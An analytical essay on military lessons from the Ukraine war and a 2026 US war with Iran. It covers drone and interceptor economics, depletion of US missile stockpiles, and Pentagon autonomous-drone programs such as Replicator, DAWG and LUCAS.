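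Other Ukrainian figures in the same article show Russia losing fewer tanks while using more bombs and long-range drones. The figures in the last column are extrapolated from the first weeks of 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian casualties | 430,000 | 418,000 | 360,000 |
| Russian tanks lost | No separate figure | 1,813 | 1,600 |
| Russian glide bombs dropped | 40,000 | 48,500 | 68,500 |
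| Russian long-range drones launched | 11,200 | 54,500 | 102,000 |

The casualty projection already looks too low, since Ukraine's Defense Ministry attributed 302,000 Russian casualties to drones alone by late October. *Russia’s Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*, from the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, put Russia's total for the whole war above 1.5 million.

Equipment losses are at least as uncertain. Ukraine's General Staff reports hits on nearly 24,000 Russian armored troop carriers, while analysts who count wrecks in photographs have confirmed about 9,200. The first figure probably includes vehicles that crews repaired, and the second excludes any that nobody photographed. Ukraine also reports destroying about 35,600 Russian artillery pieces by the end of 2025, six times the number of guns and launchers that Zabrodskyi and colleagues count at the start of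 the war. Russia brought many more out of storage, but some of the reported losses must be double counts, light mortars or damaged guns that later returned to use.

According to Euromaidan Press's figures, Russia loses about 2,400 troop carriers a year and builds 900. With storage nearly empty, the active fleet shrinks by 1,500 a year. If Russia still has about as many as the 13,842 it had before the invasion, it would run out in about nine years. Russia could slow the decline further by sending even more soldiers forward on foot, but more of them would die.

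### What happened to Excalibur

Excalibur is an American 155-millimeter artillery shell that steers itself by GPS. It also carries inertial sensors, which track its movements but become less accurate the longer it relies on them. In 2014 tests, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, found the shell 97 percent reliable. Its accuracy was better than 10 meters, so a gun crew could destroy a small target with far fewer shells than before.

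More than half of the GPS-guided shells Ukraine fired in early 2023 hit their targets, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained in 2024. The Russians then set up ground transmitters that drowned out the faint signals from GPS satellites, and over several months the hit rate fell below 10 percent.

Patt (2024), in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, told Congress of an even steeper decline, from 70 percent to 6 percent in six weeks. His source was Jack Watling, one of the RUSI researchers. Both accounts describe a decline with the same cause, but the percentages are uncertain because Ukraine fired far fewer Excaliburs toward the end of the period and observers did not see where many of them landed.

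When the hit rate falls from 50 percent to 10 percent, each hit takes five times as many shells. The Army's first full-rate order for this version was for 757 shells, and the table shows how many hits they would yield.

| Hit rate | Shells per hit | Hits from 757 shells |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | 530 |
| 50% | 2 | 379 |
| 10% | 10 | 76 |
| 6% | 17 | 45 |

An Excalibur shell costs roughly $100,000, so at a 10 percent hit rate each hit costs about $1 million. The same money would buy more than 300 ordinary shells, which jamming can't affect. Ukrainian gunners stopped using Excalibur in 2023, partly because it also took longer to program. The United States stopped sending it.

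The JDAM guidance kit fared better. Ukraine began dropping JDAM bombs in February 2023, and within weeks Russian jamming was making some miss by up to three quarters of a mile. The manufacturer delivered an improved version in May. Russia stepped up its jamming, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July but was above 60 percent for much of the year. The Ukrainians also learned to destroy jammers with drones before launching guided rockets.

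Some weapons worked well from the start. Nearly 90 percent of the GBU-39s, small American glide bombs, that aircraft dropped hit their targets. A version launched from the ground by rocket failed, and the United States was not ready to send an upgraded one until 2025, according to Reuters' *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025). Britain's Storm Shadow missile resists jamming better because it can also compare the ground below with a stored map.

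Precision weapons remained useful despite jamming, but their performance came to depend on how quickly they could be updated. Patt estimates that a new weapon in Ukraine stays at peak effectiveness for about two weeks. Ukrainian drone units with their own programmers succeeded in about half of their attacks, while those that waited for a company to change the software struggled to reach 20 percent. If the United States stockpiles thousands of identical missiles years in advance, an enemy may defeat them with a single countermeasure.

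Russia has had to adapt too. After Ukraine began jamming its FPV drones, Russia started guiding many of them through an optical fiber that unspools behind the drone. Both sides also worked on drones that can complete an attack without a radio link. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes how Russia used fiber-optic drones in 2025 to attack supply roads behind the front, which armies once did mainly with aircraft. According to CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, Ukraine used to adapt faster than Russia on the battlefield but no longer clearly does.

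### The war at the end of 2026

In May 2026 President Vladimir Putin said the war was "coming to an end", but Cole (2026) reports in *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* that the front had hardly moved by November. Russia lost slightly more ground than it gained in September and October. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, Jomini of the West (2026) counts the last week of November as the sixth straight reporting period of net Russian losses, though Ukraine gained nothing that week either, and thinks the autumn offensive has very likely run out of strength.

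The air war has grown as the ground war has slowed. On the night of November 7, Russia fired 36 ballistic missiles and Ukraine shot down four, according to *The Front Is Frozen, the War Is Burning* by the Israeli journalist Yair Navot (2026). Noonan (2026) writes in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 2, 2026* that the Kremlin is willing to let its strikes endanger foreign embassies. Ukraine is hitting back deep inside Russia with long-range drones, but only about one in ten reaches its target, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

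Talks in Abu Dhabi in November produced a prisoner exchange. Russia still demands that Ukraine give up the part of the Donbas that Russian troops have failed to take, and Ukraine refuses. Despite the attrition, neither government yet prefers the other's terms to continuing the war.

### Is this how wars will be fought?

In Lindsay's interview *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz argues that precision guidance, autonomy and commercial manufacturing have brought an era of "precise mass", in which almost any country can make large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. The United States has expensive missiles that can hit a particular window, but it would soon run out of them in a large war. As an example of the cost problem, he cites the Red Sea, where the Navy fired $2 million missiles at drones worth $20,000 to $50,000.

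Hit rates in Ukraine support his argument. A long-range drone can be worth using at a hit rate of about ten percent, roughly the rate that made Excalibur shells no longer worth firing. If each drone costs $35,000 and one in ten gets through, a hit costs $350,000, which is a low price for setting fire to an oil refinery. The defender also has to shoot at the other nine. The Pentagon is already buying cheap drones because of such arguments.

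Stephen Biddle, who had traced the lopsided victory of 1991 partly to Iraqi mistakes, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the war in Ukraine looked much like earlier wars. Heavy tank losses were not new, since Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of that year. Similar weapons had also produced very different results. Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv in 2022, where the Russian line was thin, but failed in 2023 against deep, well-prepared defenses.

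Biddle wrote before drones caused most of the casualties, and his article did not allow for a change as large as a 20-kilometer zone in which vehicles can barely move. But armies still need infantry, prepared positions and shells. In early 2026 artillery still provided about 40 percent of Ukraine's firepower at the front. Horowitz also concedes that not everything has changed, and that armies win more by using technology well than by having it first. He and Biddle disagree less than it first appears, and hardly at all about industrial endurance.

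Airpower specialists, among them David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign, blame much of the stalemate on the lack of air superiority. Air defenses have kept Russian combat aircraft from flying over Ukrainian-held territory since the spring of 2022, and Ukrainian aircraft face equally dense defenses. An air force that could fly freely would bomb the drone workshops, jammers, guns and supply trucks that keep the front from moving. Russia's glide bombs, old bombs fitted with wings and guidance kits, give some idea of the effect. *Countering Russia's Glide Bomb Warfare in Ukraine* (Zanier and Anderson, 2025) calls them Russia's most effective adaptation, even though Russian pilots have to release them from far behind the front.

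The United States has stealth aircraft, better jamming and far more practice at attacking air defenses than Russia, so it might well win the air superiority in Eastern Europe that Russia could not. It would use up a lot of missiles doing so. Air superiority at 10,000 meters would not by itself stop a drone flying at treetop height, though bombing could reduce the number of drones that reached the front. The specialists' argument is weakest for a war with China, the case that matters most to American planners, because China has more aircraft than Russia, modern air defenses, and missiles that can hit airfields before American fighters take off.

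### A land front and the western Pacific

Ukraine's front line runs for about 1,000 kilometers across fields and towns, and the war there consumes infantry, shells and short-range drones. An FPV drone with a range of 20 kilometers could not cross the Taiwan Strait, so Taiwan could use it to attack landing craft near a beach but not in the ports they came from.

Longer-range drones are slow. A propeller-driven attack drone like those Russia uses flies at about 185 kilometers an hour, so it would need nearly four hours to reach Taiwan from Okinawa. A warship could travel more than 200 kilometers in that time. Such drones would threaten airfields and fuel tanks much more than moving ships, unless they carried sensors and data links that would make them considerably more expensive.

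The Black Sea is a closer comparison to a war over Taiwan than the Donbas is. With hardly any navy, Ukraine used missiles and explosive drone boats to sink or damage about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and drive it out of its main base at Sevastopol. Taiwan could try something similar against an invasion fleet. However, the Russian ships were operating near Ukraine's coast, and Turkey had closed the straits through which Russia might have sent replacements, whereas China would have its shipyards close by.

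Ukraine's supplies mostly arrive by road and rail from Poland and other neighbors that Russia has not dared to attack. Taiwan has no such neighbor, so a country that plans to arm it after a war begins, as the West armed Ukraine, may be unable to deliver the weapons. They would have to be on the island beforehand.

Ukraine has been able to draw on economies many times larger than Russia's, but in a long war between the United States and China, China would have the most factories for building cheap drones and replacing lost ships. If American planners conclude from Ukraine that production decides wars, they also have to consider how to avoid a production contest they might lose.

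Ukraine's lesson about the need for soldiers applies more readily to a future American war, at least one that spread to Korea or Europe. Barno and Bensahel cite Army doctrine that expects 24,000 casualties a month in a major war, and a study that found a draft would take more than six months to produce its first 100,000 recruits, even under the best assumptions. At that rate, the Army would have suffered about 144,000 casualties by then, and the recruits would still need at least 12 weeks of training before going overseas.

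## The 2026 war with Iran

American forces fired their own long-range missiles and interceptors in two wars with Iran less than a year apart. They did not fight in Ukraine, and most of what the United States sent there was equipment for a land war.

The first was the Twelve-Day War of June 2025 between Israel and Iran, in which American forces helped to defend Israel and bombed Iranian nuclear sites. CSIS estimates that they fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s, which ships launch against ballistic missiles. By early 2026 the United States had about 360 THAAD interceptors left, so it had probably owned a little over 500 before the war and used almost 30 percent of them. Its eight THAAD batteries hold 48 interceptors each, or 384 in all, so it had too few to fill every launcher when the second war began.

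### From the first strikes to the blockade

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran together. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). President Trump said that American forces would destroy Iran's missiles, missile industry and navy and keep the country from getting a nuclear weapon. He also urged Iranians to take over their government once the bombing stopped.

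Iran had no chance of winning an air war. Its actions suggest that it wanted to keep its government in power and make the war expensive for everyone else. It aimed most of its fire at the Gulf states, several of which host American bases, and it claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

In the first four days Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles. A week into the war, drone launches had fallen by 83 percent and missile launches by 90 percent. American and Israeli bombing probably caused most of the decline, though Iran may also have been saving missiles. American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by April 8, when a ceasefire ended the 39-day campaign.

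The ceasefire did not end the war. In June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end it, and late that month they agreed to stop a new round of attacks on each other, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Officials Say*. By late July both governments acknowledged that the truce had collapsed. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reported on November 2 that talks through Qatar had produced altered proposals but no breakthrough.

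In early December the U.S. Navy was blockading Iran's ports, and negotiations had stalled. British maritime monitors counted six incidents involving tankers in three days and classified five as attacks. On December 4 an American F-16 went down over the strait, apparently because another American aircraft had fired at it by mistake.

The war lasted much longer than the short campaign within it. The Americans and Israelis killed Iran's leader and much of its high command almost at once, which is close to what advocates of rapid decisive operations had hoped to do. But the Iranian government survived, and more than nine months later it was still refusing American terms.

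### What the war used up

The Pentagon keeps the size of its missile stocks secret, so CSIS calculates it from public budget documents, which list how many missiles of each type the Pentagon has bought and when they are due for delivery. CSIS counts deliveries from roughly the past 20 years, the usual shelf life, and deducts 5 percent for training and testing. It then subtracts missiles that the United States fired in earlier campaigns or gave to Ukraine. To estimate how many the United States fired at Iran, CSIS combines Pentagon statements with data from Gulf countries, the list of units in the region and how those units have fought before.

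If manufacturers delivered 3,000 interceptors over 20 years, deducting 5 percent leaves 2,850, and deducting another 350 for earlier wars and gifts leaves 2,500. If Iran then fired 1,000 missiles and American crews engaged 50 to 70 percent of them with two interceptors each, the crews used 1,000 to 1,400 interceptors, or 40 to 56 percent of the stock. The range is this wide only because nobody outside the armed forces knows what share of the missiles allied crews engaged.

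An American official told ABC News that CSIS's figures for interceptors roughly matched the government's estimates. Pentagon sources told CNN that actual use of the Navy's Standard Missiles, the SM-3 and SM-6, was near the bottom of CSIS's range.

The table below combines CSIS figures from different months. The stocks and numbers fired by April come mostly from Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. The shares used by November come from J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026). Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* gives the production rates and recovery dates. The prices are rounded from recent budgets, except the JASSM's, which comes from CSIS.

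| | Stock before the war | Fired by April 8 | Share used by November | Price each | Yearly production | Back to prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 | 1,060–1,430 | Two thirds | About $4 million | 650, half for allies | Mid-2029 or later |
| THAAD | 360 | 190–290 | Half | $12–16 million | 96 | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | About 3,000 | Over 1,000 | A third | $2–3 million | Under 200 | Late 2030 |
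| JASSM | Over 3,000 | About 1,100 | A third | $2.6 million | Nearly 500 ordered | By mid-2027 |
| Precision Strike Missile | Small | Nearly half the stock | No separate figure | $1.5–2 million | 400 planned | Within months |

The Precision Strike Missile is a new Army weapon with a range of more than 500 kilometers. The Army had few when the war began, but it has ordered 964 since fiscal year 2024. In July CSIS estimated that about a third of the Standard Missiles, which come in several versions, were gone. Park expects the stocks to recover by early 2029.

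That July estimate put the use of Patriots at about half. A second CSIS study the same month, which included the exchanges of fire since April, put it at 65 percent, up from 55 percent at the ceasefire, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). The ten-point increase is about 230 of 2,330 Patriots, or more than eight months of production for American forces at current rates. American forces used them while the two sides were, officially, mostly observing a ceasefire or negotiating one.

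The THAAD stock did not change after April. CSIS originally estimated that 190 to 290 interceptors had been fired, or 53 to 81 percent of the stock. Its later figure of "around half" implies that the true number was near the low end. That would leave about 180 interceptors, enough to fill fewer than four of the eight batteries.

A force can also run short in one region while the national stock is still large. The thousand or so Tomahawks fired at Iran may have been nearly all that the ships and submarines in the area carried. A destroyer or cruiser typically carries 10 to 61. About 2,000 Tomahawks remained in the national stock, but a ship that had fired all of its own would have had to return to port to reload.

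### Switching to cheaper bombs

The United States could keep bombing Iran for 39 days because it stopped relying on its scarcest weapons. American forces began switching to cheaper munitions on the fifth day. By the fourteenth day, long-range weapons made up less than 1 percent of what they used, according to *CSIS* (2026), a summary of the November update by the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il. By that day, American aircraft had destroyed enough of Iran's air defenses to fly over much of the country and drop ordinary bombs with guidance kits.

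A JASSM costs $2.6 million, while a bomb with a JDAM kit and the same 1,000-pound payload costs less than $100,000. An aircraft that drops four such bombs instead of firing four JASSMs saves about $10 million. If the aircraft is worth $100 million, the switch saves money as long as the enemy shoots down fewer than one in ten on each mission. But at a loss rate of one in ten, a force of 100 aircraft would have about 35 left after ten missions and would have lost many of its pilots. Against strong air defenses, a commander would therefore run short of aircraft long before the switch stopped saving money.

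CSIS calls the shortage of long-range missiles a range problem. If these missiles are scarce, American forces may have to fall back on weapons that reach less than 300 miles, according to *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026). CSIS doubts that American aircraft could ever fly over China freely enough to rely on these shorter-range weapons.

American forces made no comparable switch in defending against ballistic missiles. CSIS finds no good substitute for Patriot, THAAD and the Standard Missiles, and crews used fewer of them later in the campaign mainly because Iran was firing less.

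### The price of shooting down a drone

CSIS thinks American forces rarely fired multimillion-dollar Patriots at cheap drones, despite common criticism that they did. The Gulf states may have done so in the first days of the war. American crews mostly used guns mounted on helicopters and fighters, along with air-to-air missiles. Even those missiles can be expensive to use against drones, since an AMRAAM costs $1.03 million.

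Iran's drones probably cost about $35,000 each, the price of the American copy, so an AMRAAM costs about 29 times as much as a drone. At that price, the 2,000 drones that Iran launched in the first four days would have cost $70 million, while firing one AMRAAM at each would have cost more than $2 billion.

This comparison leaves out whatever the drone was going to hit. If $V$ is the value of the damage, $h$ the chance that the drone would hit if nobody stopped it, $e$ the chance that the interceptor works and $C$ its price, then firing is worth the money when

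$$e\times h\times V>C$$

Suppose a drone with a 50 percent chance of hitting is flying toward a fuel depot, where it would do $20 million of damage. An AMRAAM that works 90 percent of the time saves $9 million on average, so the defender should fire it. If the target is a warehouse worth $500,000, the expected saving is only $225,000, and the defender should let the drone through unless there are people inside. With these chances of success, an AMRAAM is worth firing to protect anything valued above about $2.3 million. For an equally reliable interceptor that cost $50,000, the threshold would be about $111,000.

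So a defender can spend $29 for every dollar the attacker spends and still be right to shoot. The larger problem is that the defender may run out of missiles. Iran can exhaust a stock of 1,000 AMRAAMs with $35 million worth of drones, after which the next drone will reach the depot.

A scarce interceptor is therefore worth more than its price. Suppose a base has one AMRAAM left, and a drone is approaching a fuel tank worth $4 million. Firing saves $1.8 million on average, which is more than the missile costs. But there is also a 20 percent chance that another drone will attack a $100 million radar before new missiles arrive. Keeping the AMRAAM for that drone is worth $9 million on average, so the commander should not fire at the first one.

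Cheaper interceptors would help with both problems. The United States already has several, including a small laser-guided rocket and two interceptor drones, Raytheon's Coyote and Anduril's Roadrunner, but it did not have enough of them for this war. The Navy used hundreds of Standard Missiles against the Houthis off Yemen but gradually learned to shoot down more of their drones and missiles with cheaper weapons. None of these cheaper weapons can stop a ballistic missile, so they would save Patriots only where crews had been firing Patriots at drones or cruise missiles.

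### Aid to Ukraine and the official denials

CFR's *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* notes that administration officials have at different times denied a shortage, blamed President Biden for giving too many weapons to Ukraine, and predicted that manufacturers would soon speed up. CBS News' *Trump denies U.S. running low on some munitions* (2026) reported that in August Trump denied the country was running low and said vast new supplies were on the way. That same week, ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026) quoted an official who disagreed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has acknowledged that replacing the missiles will take "months and years", depending on the type.

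The explanation about Ukraine is mostly wrong. The Pentagon lists 102 kinds of equipment that it sent there, worth $85 billion, and most of it was for fighting on the ground. CSIS found only four that American forces also used in the air war against Iran: Patriots, an older Army missile called ATACMS, missiles that home in on radars, and shoulder-fired Stingers.

Patriots are the one important exception. About 600 have gone to Ukraine since 2022. Even if every one had come from American stocks, that would be well under half of the roughly 1,550 used in the war with Iran. Many did not, because European countries supplied some and others went straight from the factory, though American forces might otherwise have received the factory deliveries. But nearly all the missing Tomahawks, JASSMs and THAADs would still be gone even if the United States had never helped Ukraine.

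The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in July that the armed forces had everything they needed to carry out the president's orders. CSIS judged that this was true of Iran, but even if it was, that is little evidence that they would have what they needed for a later war with China.

The current war with Iran and a possible war with China are connected because both would draw on the same interceptors. CFR reports that a shortage of interceptors helped persuade Trump to call off a major attack on Iran in July. If so, the shortage was limiting American choices in the current war before the stocks ran out. Even with enough Patriots for another round with Iran, a president may decide against it because he might need them against China.

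Before the war, General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff until Hegseth removed him, warned that missile-defense munitions would be in short supply into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* (2026).

### Raising production

In 39 days, the Pentagon fired almost 12 years' worth of Tomahawks, based on the average of 86 a year it ordered over the past decade. The administration has signed agreements with manufacturers to expand their factories. Patriot production is supposed to rise to 2,000 a year by 2030, THAAD to 400, Tomahawk to more than 1,000 and the SM-6 to more than 500.

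These are goals for capacity, and Park warns that capacity is not the same as production. The expansion would still matter a great deal if it worked. Suppose Patriot production rises in equal steps from 650 in 2026 to 2,000 in 2030, and American forces keep getting half. If they started in 2027, replacing the roughly 1,550 Patriots they used would take until the middle of 2029. If production stayed at 650 a year, it would take until late 2031.

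The United States could refill its missile stocks faster by keeping missiles meant for its allies. Seventeen other countries use the Patriot, and Ukraine needs it against Russian ballistic missiles. Japan has reportedly been told that its 400 Tomahawks may arrive late. The 2026 defense strategy relies on allies to handle a second war, and delaying their missiles would weaken that part of the plan.

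More money cannot do much to replenish stockpiles in the next few years. Park estimates that the Pentagon will need about six months to sign a contract for the JASSMs in the fiscal 2027 budget, that the first missile will come 36 months after that, and that the rest will take another 11 months. If Congress had provided the money on October 1, 2026, the first day of the fiscal year, the last missile would arrive in about March 2031. CSIS says the problem is time, not money, and both parties have supported the spending. In PBS's *U.S. will need years to replenish stockpiles of advanced weapons*, Mark Cancian of CSIS gives some credit to the Biden administration for starting the expansion and to the Trump administration for greatly increasing the funding.

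The new orders suggest that the Pentagon wants more interceptors than it had before the war. The Army has asked for 3,203 Patriots, more than the entire prewar stock, and 857 THAADs, more than twice the prewar stock. With what is left, that would make about 4,000 Patriots and 1,000 THAADs, not counting earlier orders still in production. Fein's minimum for a war with China was 7,082 Patriots and 1,394 THAADs.

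It is harder to say how many munitions the Pentagon thinks are enough. GAO's audit, published on November 19, 2026 (GAO-27-109420), found no overall plan linking production to requirements, partly because no one is responsible for creating one, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *The military lacks an 'overarching plan' to improve munition stockpiles*. Pentagon officials largely agreed with GAO's recommendations.

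The lack of an overall plan matters even when factories are already producing as much as they can, because the services are placing enormous orders at the same time and some of their missiles may need the same parts. If two missile makers each plan to double output and both depend on one rocket-motor factory, that factory has to double its output too, or the services will compete for its motors. An overall plan would also help whoever has to decide whether the next motor should go into a Patriot or a THAAD.

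Dilts (2026), in *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, wants an industry suited to wars of both precision and attrition. Refilling the old stockpile would not be enough, because factories may lose their orders again once they have replaced the missiles fired at Iran. CSIS warns that a few years of hurried buying will not create the spare capacity needed for a long war.

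### From Iran to China

Some of the evidence from Iran applies directly to a war with China. Tomahawks would take just as long to build, ships would still have to return to port to reload, and the same THAAD batteries would have to defend Guam. The war also showed that a low-level conflict can keep using up interceptors for months after the main campaign.

The rate of use is a much poorer guide, because it depended on how quickly Iran's fire declined. If China launched 125 ballistic missiles a day, about Iran's average in the first four days, the 2,750 that the Pentagon counts within range of Taiwan, Japan or Guam would last 22 days. Firing two interceptors at each missile, the defenders would need 5,500, about twice the prewar American stock of Patriots and THAADs together. If China's fire instead fell by 90 percent after a week, as Iran's did, they would need about 2,100 interceptors over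 the same 22 days.

China would probably be much better than Iran at keeping up its fire, especially if fear of escalation kept American forces from bombing its launchers. Chinese targets are also more numerous than Iran's, harder to hit and quicker to recover (CNAS, 2026).

American forces would not necessarily fire more interceptors in a war with China. Fein thinks Chinese missiles could close Andersen Air Force Base on Guam within days. Crews might then lose their launchers and radars before they had used all their interceptors. The United States has received only 13 of the radars that guide THAAD, and a battery without one cannot find its targets. The United States could therefore lose the base with interceptors left over, which a count of interceptors alone would not predict.

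The war with Iran provides even less evidence about fighting at sea. An American submarine sank an Iranian frigate with a heavy torpedo, a weapon that CNAS considers dangerously scarce. But Iran's navy was small, and the 39-day campaign did not test how many torpedoes and antiship missiles it would take to destroy an invasion fleet.

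## From the Third Offset to Replicator and its successors

In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for a third offset strategy. The first had relied on nuclear warheads, and the second on sensors and guided weapons, to make up for the Warsaw Pact's larger forces. By 2014 China and Russia had good guided weapons too, so the United States could no longer expect to be the only side that usually hit its targets. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, wanted to regain the lead with artificial intelligence and autonomous machines.

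Robert Work expected people and machines to fight as teams. He liked to cite a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Software might sort through reports from thousands of sensors while an officer decided what to attack, or one pilot might direct several unmanned aircraft. The main aim was to restore American technological dominance rather than match China's numbers.

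Some of the experiments did use many cheap machines. In October 2016 three Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and the drones flew in formation without individual pilots. But the services did not buy such drones in large numbers. The Pentagon largely stopped using the name Third Offset after the administration changed in 2017.

In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman (2026) blame part of the slow progress on military culture. Kathleen Hicks was deputy secretary of defense from 2021 to 2025, and Aaron Sherman was her speechwriter. Their main example is an unmanned carrier aircraft that the Navy planned to use for surveillance and attack. The Navy first lowered its requirements, then turned the aircraft into a tanker to refuel crewed fighters. Hicks and Sherman concede that this may have been the wisest course. Carrier fighters need more range against China,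 so the change is not clear proof of prejudice against drones.

### Replicator

On August 28, 2023, Hicks announced Replicator, a Pentagon plan to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, at sea, in the air and in other domains. They would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. Hicks wanted them to help overcome China's "advantage in mass: more ships, more missiles, more forces". The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that spreading combat power over many machines would make that power harder for China to destroy, and might lead China to fire expensive interceptors at cheap drones.

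An ordinary new program would have waited about two years for its first funding. Hicks's staff therefore chose systems that the services were already developing and tried to speed up production. The effort cost about $1 billion over two years, or roughly 0.06 percent of the defense budget each year. Even that was difficult to find. Congress passed the 2024 budget six months late, and a congressman warned the Pentagon not to take the money from long-range antiship missiles. Hicks and Sherman say the money came from less important, underspent accounts.

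The Pentagon kept most of the list secret. The systems it confirmed include the Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles until its operator picks a target and then dives into it, and two drones made by Anduril, the Altius-600 and Ghost-X. By November 2024 more than 30 companies had won contracts, and three quarters of them were not traditional defense contractors.

By the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands, according to current and former officials (DefenseScoop, 2025). T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase of Replicator, said that thousands more were on contract and called the result "sort of, mission accomplished" (Aviation Today, 2025). Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025 and that they cannot say whether it met its goal. On the public record, Replicator missed the deadline,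 but it still delivered working drones in about the time an ordinary program takes to get its first budget.

The systems also cost more than the word "attritable" suggests. If the $1 billion had bought 3,000 of them, each would have cost about $330,000, including its share of the software. A military could tolerate losses at that price, but it could not use the systems as freely as Ukraine uses drones.

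### Requests, appropriations and deliveries

Defense One (2026) reports that Replicator was "limping along" by 2025, until the Pentagon dissolved it and moved its work to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Hicks and Sherman think the work survived under other names. In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put DAWG and the Pentagon's counter-drone task force under a single manager for unmanned systems. The Pentagon also plans to open an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, by October 2027. If it opens on time, the effort will have gone through four organizational arrangements in about four years.

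The amounts of money in circulation differ enormously, partly because they measure different things:

| | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| DAWG, fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Provided |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | Requested |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027 | $1 billion | Proposed in a House bill |
| Rapid production of cheap, accurate systems | At least $7.7 billion | Appropriated in 2025, over 90 percent unspent in August 2026 |
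| Drone Dominance, small attack drones | $1 billion | Appropriated in 2025 |
| Ten counter-drone awards, September 2026 | Over $5 billion | Contract ceilings, with $50 million committed |
| 30 medium robotic ships | About $1.2 billion | Planned purchase |
| Unmanned and counter-drone systems for the Middle East, 2026 | About $782 million | Delivered |

The $54.6 billion request is about 240 times what DAWG received the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) said it might be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office. Some of the growth is a change in bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all the department's unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance.

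Most of the money also depends on a reconciliation bill, a special budget law that the Senate can pass by a simple majority, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The House Appropriations Committee put $1 billion for DAWG in its regular 2027 defense bill, along with $1.4 billion for the counter-drone task force. The committee was not dealing with the reconciliation money, so the $1 billion does not represent a 98 percent cut. Still, a company that hired workers expecting the full $54.6 billion would be taking a considerable risk.

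Contract announcements can mislead in the same way. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards*, found that the government had committed $50 million, less than 1 percent of the announced total. The rest depended on Congress. Harper (2026), in *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M*, reported the average price of the robotic ships. They are much cheaper than destroyers, but the Navy would be unlikely to consider them expendable at $40 million each.

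Drone Dominance is the program most like Ukraine's use of drones. The Pentagon wants 300,000 short-range drones and hopes to bring the price down to $2,300 each. It holds contests called Gauntlets and orders from the companies that score highest. *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026) reported in June that the department had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones to the services. After the second contest, in September, the department planned to buy about 60,000, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

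These are large numbers by American standards, but Ukrainians counted nearly 7,000 Russian attack drones of this type a day in February 2026. At that rate, 60,000 drones would last less than nine days and all 300,000 about six weeks. Even a military armed with cheap drones could run out of them early in a long war if the factories making them were too small.

### LUCAS and the war with Iran

The best-known American drone of this kind is LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, developed it by copying Iran's Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that flies into its target and explodes. SpektreWorks first showed LUCAS publicly in July 2025, and by December the United States had sent a squadron of them to the Middle East.

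American forces used LUCAS drones against Iran in the first strikes of the 2026 war. Fortune (2026) quotes U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, as saying these were the first one-way attack drones it had used in combat. Each costs about $35,000. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said his forces had launched "countless" drones, but Aerospace America could get no further details. Outsiders therefore don't know how many drones reached Iran or what they hit.

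Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported in March that Pentagon leaders had called the LUCAS drone indispensable. That claim is hard to assess without numbers. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 39 days, and they had only a small number of LUCAS drones.

Deliveries rose later in the year. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) carries a Pentagon announcement that the Middle East had received over 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 unmanned boats and submarines. The other roughly 24,000 systems, about 95 percent of the total, were for defense against drones. The Pentagon did not say how many of the attack drones were LUCAS. If all were, and each cost $35,000, they accounted for about $45 million of the $782 million.

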